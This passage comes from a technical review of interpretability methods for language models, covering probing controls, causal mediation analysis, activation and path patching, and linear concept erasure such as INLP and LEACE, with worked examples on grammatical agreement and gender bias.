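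They also tried a second code, which counts the probe's own weights toward the description length and removes units the probe does not need. At layer 0, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, while the one for random tags kept 214 and 137. Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was never shorter for them.

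Both remedies are still current. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description-length probes. But both measures, like accuracy, depend on the kind of probe and its training data.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much information the hidden states R contain about a property T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

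I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can make the remaining uncertainty smaller than it really is, and an imperfect probe makes it look larger. If H_q(T | R) is the uncertainty measured with a probe q, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues argue that one should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex, because a better probe gives a closer estimate of how much information the representation carries about a linguistic property. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe's success shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, there is no difference.

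This has an awkward consequence. A model like BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence S and nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on S can add information about T, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which they consider a mild assumption because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. One could then, in principle, recover a sentence from BERT's hidden states, so those states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the bare text. The states of an untrained network with the same property would contain just as much, and a perfect probe would only reveal facts about the language.

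Their own experiment illustrates that real probes are not perfect. They trained deep probes on a multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT came out ahead in only five languages. In the other six, the measured gain was negative. The true gain can't be negative, since BERT's states are supposed to determine the word, so the probes had failed to extract information that was there. For labels on dependency links, BERT was ahead in every language, but by 12% at most.

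The natural reply is that networks work by making information easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and ask for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. They say none exists, except possibly in work by Xu and colleagues, also from 2020. Xu and colleagues define usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that the best predictor *from a specified family* can achieve. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing.

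Suppose units a and b are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and a noun is plural when exactly one of them is 1. The pair determines the number, but a linear probe trained to give accurate probabilities can do no better than assign 50% to singular and 50% to plural for every noun, so it extracts 0 bits. If the next layer computes a unit c that is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, a linear probe can read the number from c and extracts 1 bit, even though the layer has added no mutual information between the representation and the number.

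The definition still requires someone to choose the family. For testing whether a model uses the information, the right family would resemble the model's later layers. Attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, which partly justifies linear probes. But an MLP then applies a nonlinear function, and many layers may follow, so a model could use information that no linear probe can read. The same difficulty came up again in 2025 in the dispute over alignment maps, which translate hidden states into the variables of a hypothesised algorithm.

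Some evidence links ease of extraction to behaviour, though only as a correlation. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, who found that the easier a property was to extract, measured by description length, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it.

### What the model's training contributed

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, worked out conditions under which a probe's success must be at least partly due to the model's training. They used a small programming language instead of English because they needed to know exactly how the text was generated. Each program moves a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on texts containing the starting grid, the final grid and the actions, but not the grids in between. After each action, the probe had to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it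 faced a rock.

The rules of the language affect the probe's accuracy by several routes. They shape the text that the model learns from, and they also supply the labels for training and testing the probe. Only the first route is evidence about the model. To isolate it, Jin and Rinard compared the true rules M with altered rules M′, under which "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when the model's training text follows rules A and the probe's labels follow rules B. The contribution of the model's training is

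acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring the second term would require training another language model, which is very expensive for large models. The altered rules only redistribute the same movements among the same commands, so a mismatch between model and probe should be no more harmful in one direction than in the other. If acc(M, M′) is at least as high as acc(M′, M), then

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

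The right-hand side needs only the existing model and two probes. If it is positive, the model's training must have contributed something, however complex the probe is. (Jin and Rinard also require acc(M′, M′) to be at least as high as acc(M, M), so that the conclusion holds whichever set of rules serves as the baseline.)

The difference was positive for linear probes and for probes with one or two hidden layers, but higher raw accuracy did not reliably mean a larger difference. The largest probe scored about 51% on grids after six to ten actions, which the model could have seen as final grids in training, and the difference was about 15 points. On grids after fewer or more actions, it scored about 58%, but the difference was only about 7 points.

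The result depends on which rules are altered. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right turns, the difference was around zero, probably because the robot's new path was usually a mirror image of the old one and the labels were very similar. They argue that one positive result with a valid baseline is enough, and that a null result is not evidence against the model.

This method seems hard to apply to grammar, because it would require an alternative set of rules that generates different text. Jin and Rinard ask what the data would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and they doubt that part of speech allows a valid baseline. The method is causal, but the intervention it considers is on the training data. It can therefore show that training put information into the hidden states, but not that the model uses that information when it writes a program.

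### Properties the task does not need

A probe can pass all these checks, showing that a property is clearly in the hidden states, easy to extract and there because of training, even when the model does not need the property. This was the case in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with subject number. They used what they call a control dataset, in which every training example has the same value of the property, so tracking it cannot help with the task. They also tested object number and verb tense this way.

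The probe's accuracy hardly fell for subject number. Neither selectivity nor description length would have revealed the problem, because both measure how a probe extracts information from the states, and the states did contain this information.

The result does not carry over directly to language models, because a subject's number helps to predict verbs and pronouns. It would be hard to find ordinary text where knowing the number didn't help predict anything.

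### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores make better grammatical judgements, as one might expect if models rely on the syntax that probes find. The study covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 that read from left to right, seven that read in both directions like BERT, and four that combine the two designs. Christopher Manning, one of the inventors of the structural probe, is a co-author.

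For each model, they trained three linear probes on trees for newspaper text:

- the structural probe, which predicts the distance between words in the tree
- an orthogonal version of it, which can only rotate the hidden states and rescale each dimension, and is less prone to memorising the training trees
- a head word probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on

They used the layer that worked best and subtracted each word's initial vector from its hidden state to reduce the influence of word meaning. They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and measured the share of links that each probe recovered.

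A model with better hidden states in general might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, without one explaining the other. To allow for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe that has nothing to do with sentence structure. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their vectors in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. They then fitted the regression

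y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

with one data point per model, where y is BLiMP accuracy, x₁ is the score of a syntactic probe and x₂ is the score of the control probe. They also fitted it without x₂, with these results for BLiMP as a whole:

| Syntactic probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
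| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant, with or without the control probe. The best probe explains about 5% of the differences between models. For subject-verb agreement, where tree structure should matter most, all three slopes are slightly negative and far from significant.

Anaphor agreement, as in "The girls saw themselves" against "The girls saw herself", was the exception among the 13 phenomena that Agarwal and colleagues analysed separately. The structural probe (p = 0.019) and its orthogonal version (p = 0.002) both predicted accuracy on it, even after correction for the number of tests. Agarwal and colleagues think the result is probably spurious. Their control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well (p = 0.009), so a probe without any syntax can match a grammatical test by accident. Nearly all models also do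 very well on anaphor agreement, which leaves little variation to explain. Despite these reasons for caution, it would be fairer to call the result unexplained, because the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement itself and the syntactic probes' fit survived when the control probe was added to the regression.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the model has to choose "aggravate" over "aggravates", and the critical link joins "prints" to the verb. They checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in the same sentences in which the model chose correctly, for two difficult kinds of subject-verb agreement and two difficult kinds of filler-gap dependency. In three of the four, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

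The match rate can't simply be compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping, because it also depends on how often each outcome occurs. If the probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 60% of the pairs, unrelated outcomes would match 58% of the time, and the highest possible rate would be 70%. A separate comparison by Agarwal and colleagues avoids this problem. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they tested whether the probe recovered more of the tree in sentences where the model chose correctly. Only eight sets showed a significant difference of this kind in at least five of the 32 models.

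These results count against using probe scores to rank models' grammatical ability. They are much weaker evidence about whether any one model uses its syntactic representations. All 32 models could rely on tree structure in the same way and differ on BLiMP for other reasons, such as how they handle rare words or implausible sentences. The slope would then be near zero, even though damaging the tree information would impair every model. A strong correlation would not have shown that the models use these representations either, because larger models might simply be better at both tasks.

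The overall regression is also imprecise. The reported slope and p-value for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope. At the upper end, a model whose probe recovers 10 points more of the tree would score 3 points higher on BLiMP, which is substantial when the models' overall scores span only about 10 points.

The sentence-level tests come closer to showing whether a model uses what a probe finds, because they compare successes and failures within the same model. A probe can still miss a link that the model represents in another form, or find one that the model does not use in that case. A model can also depend on information whose quality does not predict its score, so Agarwal and colleagues are wrong to write that their negative finding "preempts" the question of use. Lasri and colleagues answered that question for grammatical number by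 removing it from BERT's hidden states and observing the model's choice of verb. Amnesic probing applies the same idea to other properties.

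## Causal mediation analysis and activation patching, from 2020

In causal mediation analysis, a researcher changes one word of the input, observes how the output changes, and measures how much of that change passes through one chosen part of the network, the mediator. This requires no probe, whereas erasing a property from a hidden state requires finding the property there first, usually with a probe.

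### Total, direct and indirect effects

The method comes from causal inference, the study of what would happen under different actions. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains it with a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so the drug works both directly and through aspirin. To isolate the aspirin route, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug. The resulting change in recovery is the natural indirect effect, called "natural" because the researcher doesn't choose the aspirin dose.

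This is rarely possible with patients, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, but it is easy with a neural network. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) ran language models on two versions of a sentence and copied internal values from one run into the other. Their mediators were attention heads and single units (usually called neurons in this literature).

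Take the base sentence b, "The key to the cabinets", and the changed sentence c, "The keys to the cabinets", and let y be the ratio p(are)/p(is). Imagine a weak model that the plural "cabinets" misleads, so that y is 2 even for the singular subject. Three further runs give the three effects:

| Effect | Sentence fed in | Mediator | y | Relative to the base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total (TE) | c, "The keys…" | left alone | 10 | 10/2 − 1 = 4 |
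| Natural direct (NDE) | c, "The keys…" | held at its value from b | 6 | 6/2 − 1 = 2 |
| Natural indirect (NIE) | b, "The key…" | set to its value from c | 4 | 4/2 − 1 = 1 |

If z_b and z_c are the mediator's values in the two runs, the formulas are

TE = y(c) / y(b) − 1

NDE = y(c, z_b) / y(b) − 1

NIE = y(b, z_c) / y(b) − 1

Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over many sentences. Pearl's main definitions use plain differences, such as y(b, z_c) − y(b), but they divided these differences by y(b) because the ratio y varied so much between sentences.

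In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to 3, but the total effect is 4. The remaining 1 appears only when the mediator and the rest of the network change together. Pearl's paper gives an extreme case in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug cures the patient.

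The sum becomes exact if one feeds in "The keys to the cabinets" and measures the indirect effect by setting the mediator back to its singular value. The ratio then falls from 10 to 6, a drop of 2 relative to the base, and adding the direct effect of 2 gives the total effect of 4. *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* (2017) defines the natural indirect effect this way. The term therefore refers to two different quantities, here 1 and 2, and the difference between them matters for transformers.

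Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of about 93. Across 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, the average total effect was 112.3 for GPT-2 small and 0.12 for the same network with random weights. They also changed units at the position of the profession word, starting with those that had the largest individual effects, and needed only 4% of the units to match the total effect.

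The individual effects of all the units added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for changing them together, which is a reason to doubt that a small set of gender units each contributes separately. Part of this gap comes from the measure. If two units each double the ratio independently, each has an effect of 1, but their joint effect is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. For attention heads, which Vig and colleagues tested on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the sum of the individual effects was within about 11% of the joint effect. These effects were also much smaller, and small relative changes combine almost by addition.

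### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to subject-verb agreement. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet with 300 sentence beginnings for each of six constructions. In two constructions the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". In the other four, one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates them, as in "The mother behind the cars approves". The intervention changed the subject's number, and y was the probability of the verb form that was wrong for the original subject, divided by the probability of the form that was right for it.

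With this set-up the total effect has a simple meaning. If the correct form is P_sg times as probable as the wrong one after the singular subject, and P_pl times after the plural, then

TE = P_sg × P_pl − 1

Total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. An effect of 1,000 corresponds to a preference of roughly 32 to 1 in each direction. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effect, while nouns between them lowered it. Larger models chose the correct verb form more often but did not reliably have larger effects.

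To find where models compute subject-verb agreement, Finlayson and colleagues measured the indirect effect of every unit and averaged the top 5% in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effect in GPT-2 rose towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked at the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only one. In GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were close to zero after the word vectors, so the patterns come from training. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two distinct mechanisms for agreement.

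The position of the intervention can explain part of the contrast. This study follows Vig and colleagues' procedure, in which the researcher changes units at the position of the altered word. If the subject is the last word, GPT-2 predicts the verb from that same position, so changes in the final layers act on the prediction directly. If another word follows the subject, changes at the top must have zero effect, because no attention step remains to carry the information to the later position. The architecture does not account for the second peak in the upper-middle layers, which matches the layers where probes find the most syntax.

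Evidence from BERT also suggests that architecture does not fully explain the two patterns. BERT predicts the verb at the mask's position, which is never the subject's position. Yet Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found two patterns in BERT too. They translated the test sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and compared a BERT-type model for each language with multilingual BERT and XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model. Every language had one pattern for subjects adjacent to the verb and another for subjects separated from it. They leave open whether these patterns reflect two mechanisms or one whose result the model uses differently.

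To check whether the units were specific to agreement, Mueller, Xia and Linzen also measured indirect effects for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable" and for plausible descriptions such as "red apple". The 30 units with the largest effects on these phrases hardly overlapped with the top 30 for any agreement construction, while different agreement constructions shared many units. Different languages shared far fewer. The overlap between languages was still above chance for every construction in XGLM, but not for most constructions in multilingual BERT.

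Mueller, Xia and Linzen found that, for simple agreement, changing the subject's number barely affected multilingual BERT's preference between verb forms, with a total effect close to zero. When they changed only the most influential units, the effect rose to about 340, apparently because many other units push weakly in the opposite direction and normally cancel them. They argue that behavioural tests therefore underestimate how sensitive such models are to syntax. However, the 340 comes from an artificial mixture, with some units at their plural values and the rest at their singular ones. On ordinary sentences, the opposing units are active too, and the model's preference is weak.

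Agreement units also overlap more between similar constructions. Finlayson and colleagues scored the constructions for syntactic similarity, and the scores closely matched the overlap between units in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium. They chose this layer because it matched best of the model's 24, so other layers may be organised differently. Results for attention heads were inconsistent. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes the role of individual heads in shared syntactic mechanisms as still largely unexplored.

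### Patching components and paths

Activation patching uses the same operation to search a whole network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean input, which produces the behaviour of interest, and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, which does not.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one internal value with the saved one.

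The researcher repeats the last run for each component and position. A common measure is the share of the behaviour that the patch restores:

restored share = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD, the logit difference, is the score for "are" minus the score for "is" before the softmax. It equals the natural logarithm of p(are)/p(is). In the example, the logarithms of 2, 10 and 4 are 0.69, 2.30 and 1.39, so patching the mediator restores 0.70/1.61, or about 43%.

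*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then moving to single heads. But a patched head affects everything after it. Suppose patching a head that reads "keys" changes the verb. The head might affect the output directly, or it might pass number to a later head that does. Path patching separates these routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to trace connections between attention heads:

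1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Rerun the original sentence with the sending head's output from the other sentence, keep all the other heads at their original values, and record what the receiving component would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiving component changed to the recorded value.

Any change in the output then comes from the connection between the two components, which may pass through the MLPs but not through the intermediate heads, because those were held fixed.

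Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁ computes

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. A researcher can replace one occurrence with the other sentence and leave the remaining three unchanged. To test a hypothesis about which paths matter, the researcher replaces the input to all the other paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

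Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested an established explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and another uses those marks to find what followed "N" last time. On a scale where 0% means the induction heads have no effect, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of their effect in a small two-layer model. Adding paths through other heads raised the figure to 48.6%. An explanation can therefore include the right components and still omit most of what contributes to the behaviour.

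### Choices that change the result

A researcher can corrupt the input by swapping a word, as in all the agreement studies above, or by adding random noise to the word's vector. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". With noise, patching groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16. With word swaps, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

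Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason in GPT-2 small, using the heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified. In the earlier example, the model has to predict whether Mary or John receives the apple. Some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer attention recovered the full logit difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing information, and they recommend word swaps where possible.

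The results also depend on which word is altered. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "Mary", patching identified at most one of the three name movers, but almost every variant identified all three when they altered the first "Mary" and "John". Each patch traces only what differs between the two inputs. For agreement, swapping "keys" for "key" traces number, while swapping "keys" for "doors" would trace the identity of the noun.

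Probability is a poor output measure for finding components that lower the score of the correct answer. Two heads in GPT-2 do this to the correct name. If corruption has already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Because of this limit, Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads when they measured probability. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it is unaffected by heads that raise the scores of all names equally.

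Patching several layers at once can exaggerate an effect. Patching five neighbouring MLP layers together gave a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects when the input was corrupted with noise and the effect was measured in probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first, and interpreting a joint result as the effect of the whole group.

They tested only patches that restore a behaviour. Inserting a value from the corrupted input into a run on the clean input can instead destroy it. If either of two heads is enough to produce "are", restoring one head's value brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. That inference fails when the model needs both heads,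 because restoring one leaves the output unchanged even though that head is necessary.

The choice of output measure can change which direction shows the larger effect, even with the same four runs. In the "key" example, restoring the mediator raises the ratio from 2 to 4, a quarter of the total change of 8, while destroying it lowers the ratio from 10 to 6, which is half. On the logarithmic scale the order reverses, and restoring accounts for 43% of the total change while destroying accounts for 32%.

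### Compensation and interaction

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers and found that a later layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage such compensation. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. The measured effect of an ablation is what remains after later layers adjust.

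*Interpretability in the Wild* found "backup name movers" in GPT-2 only by disabling the main name movers as a group. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) later measured how the backup heads' contributions changed when the name movers were disabled. One head's contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

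Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that patching a single component always risks mixing its effect with an interaction. The reason is that later layers read the patched value from the residual stream together with unpatched values from the rest of the network. The interaction is

INT = y(c) − y(b, z_c) − y(c, z_b) + y(b)

With the illustrative ratios, the interaction is 10 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 2. This equals the mediator's effect when one destroys the behaviour (10 − 6 = 4) minus its effect when one restores it (4 − 2 = 2). On the logarithmic scale the interaction is −0.18, so even its sign can depend on the output measure.

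They also derived what makes it large:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is how far changing the input moves the component's output, and δ_B is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. H̄ measures the average curvature of the later computation. If that computation is linear over the relevant range, H̄ is zero and the effects add up. Otherwise, the interaction tends to grow with the distance between the two runs.

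Work on agreement uses minimal pairs, which limit this problem by keeping the two runs close. When the two inputs differed only in a noun's number, restoring and destroying ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For the sentences about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.92 when the inputs differed only by a swap of names already in the sentence, but 0.51 when all three names were replaced with new ones. Replacing all three names in GPT-2 Medium gave a correlation of 0.15.

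With more distant inputs, the two directions can give very different results for the same head. Restoring one name mover raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Destroying it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. For the heads that detect the repeated name, by contrast, it was restoring that had almost no effect, because with three new names the rest of the network had no repetition to act on.

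Groups of components can also interact in ways that no ranking of single heads could predict. Disabling the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but disabling all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when it is disabled.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it, because its size and sign indicate when a component's importance depends on the rest of the network. Computing it requires the two ordinary runs and only one patch in each direction. Path patching helps with compensation because it stops intermediate heads from responding. Disabling components in groups can reveal backups, but even 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to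 account for every interaction. Such a search is infeasible for large models, so researchers need some prior idea of which components belong together.

### Location and content

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. *The Same But Different* (2024) likewise notes that path patching alone identifies only which heads are important. If patching a state from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" flips the verb from "is" to "are", that state carries something that differs between the two sentences and affects the verb. This could be the subject's number, the identity of the word "keys", or a preference for "are" that earlier layers have already computed.

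Further patches can distinguish between these possibilities. A state from "The doors to the cabinet" shares only number with "keys", so if patching it in has the same effect, the identity of the noun is not responsible. If the state also changes "itself" to "themselves" in a suitable sentence, a preference for one verb form would not fully explain the effect. Interchange interventions extend such checks to compare the network systematically with a hypothesised algorithm. But patching a whole state replaces everything in it that differs between the two runs. Testing number alone requires changing only the part of the state that encodes number.

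## Erasing and editing what a probe finds, from 2020

A linear probe for grammatical number can guide an edit that targets number alone. The probe scores a hidden state by how far it lies along one direction, so a researcher can delete or reverse the state's component along that direction and then let the model finish its computation. If the model uses that component to choose between "is" and "are", deleting it should make the choice less accurate, and reversing it should change the verb.

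### Projecting a direction away

Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The component of h along w is w·h, and deleting it gives

h′ = h − (w·h) w

For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 2), w·h is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) from h leaves h′ = (−0.32, 0.24). This vector has no component along w, because 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0. Applying the same operation to every state makes the probe give them all the same score, so its predictions are no better than guessing.

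A new probe may still succeed by using a different direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project every state onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that have no component along its directions.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and project again.
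4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

INLP is designed to remove everything that a linear classifier can use, but it doesn't protect against other classifiers. On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender associations from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered them with 85.0% accuracy.

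One round of the projection above may not be enough. Suppose the average plural state minus the average singular state is (1, 2), while the best probe has the direction (0.6, 0.8). These directions can differ when the units vary together. After the first round, the averages still differ by (−0.32, 0.24), and a second probe can use that difference. Erasing it too would leave no dimensions of a two-number state. Erasing the direction (1, 2) in the first round would instead make the averages equal and keep one dimension. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this kind of single projection on gender in word vectors. The projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

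### Stronger guarantees

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched directly for the projection that does most harm to the best possible probe. If ℓ is the loss of a probe θ on the label y of state x, the problem is

min_θ max_P Σ ℓ(y, θᵀPx)

where the projection P may remove at most k directions. Training alternates between improving the probe and changing P to make the probe worse. For linear regression there is an exact solution. For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues had to use an approximation, called R-LACE, so its success there is an experimental result.

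Using R-LACE to remove one direction from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession barely changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions for a similar effect on gender, and accuracy on professions fell to 71.9%. Non-linear classifiers could still recover gender from GloVe vectors with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

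*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact solution for classification as well. It rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the hidden states have the same average for every label. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, uses such a loss. An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal, and the method finds the one that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the states:

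r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average state. W rescales the centred states so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x.

For a property with two values, LEACE moves each state along the difference between the two values' average states until the best least-squares probe gives it a neutral score. In the two-number example, INLP moves a state along the probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8), while LEACE moves it along (1, 2). Both methods make this probe useless, but only LEACE makes the averages equal.

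The guarantee applies to a whole dataset, not to every part of it. Suppose a unit's activation is higher for plural subjects than for singular ones, and lower by the same amount for plural objects than for singular ones. If all four groups are the same size, the singular and plural averages are equal and LEACE leaves the unit unchanged, but a probe trained only on subjects can still read grammatical number from it. Ravfogel and colleagues had noted the same limitation of INLP. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes the global guarantee from one that holds separately within each class of the main task. It adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples even when the averages are equal.

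### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased six properties from its last layer, one at a time. Because any large deletion may impair the model, they also ran a control for each property, erasing as many random directions as INLP had removed.

In the first experiment, BERT received complete sentences and had to reproduce each word, which it did with 94% accuracy before any erasure:

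| Property erased | Directions erased, of 768 | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
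| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency links, parts of speech and named entities are important for word prediction. The table hardly supports this for dependency links. INLP removed almost the entire hidden state, and random erasure did nearly as much harm, so only about 5 of the 87 lost points are specific to dependency links. The evidence is much clearer for coarse part of speech, where INLP lowered the score by 32 points and random erasure lowered it by 4.

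The probe read phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing them did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with importance for word prediction. That is weak evidence by itself, because a correlation across six properties must reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. INLP also removed very different numbers of directions for different properties, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't imply importance for word prediction, but it holds only for the last layer. When the researchers masked the words, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries did reduce accuracy in some middle layers.

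The masked experiment also gives the best evidence that erasure can target a particular property. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random erasure lowered it to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on words with few alternatives in their class. It fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the erasure, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, its noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. We would expect this pattern if the model had lost information about word classes, but general damage would not obviously produce it.

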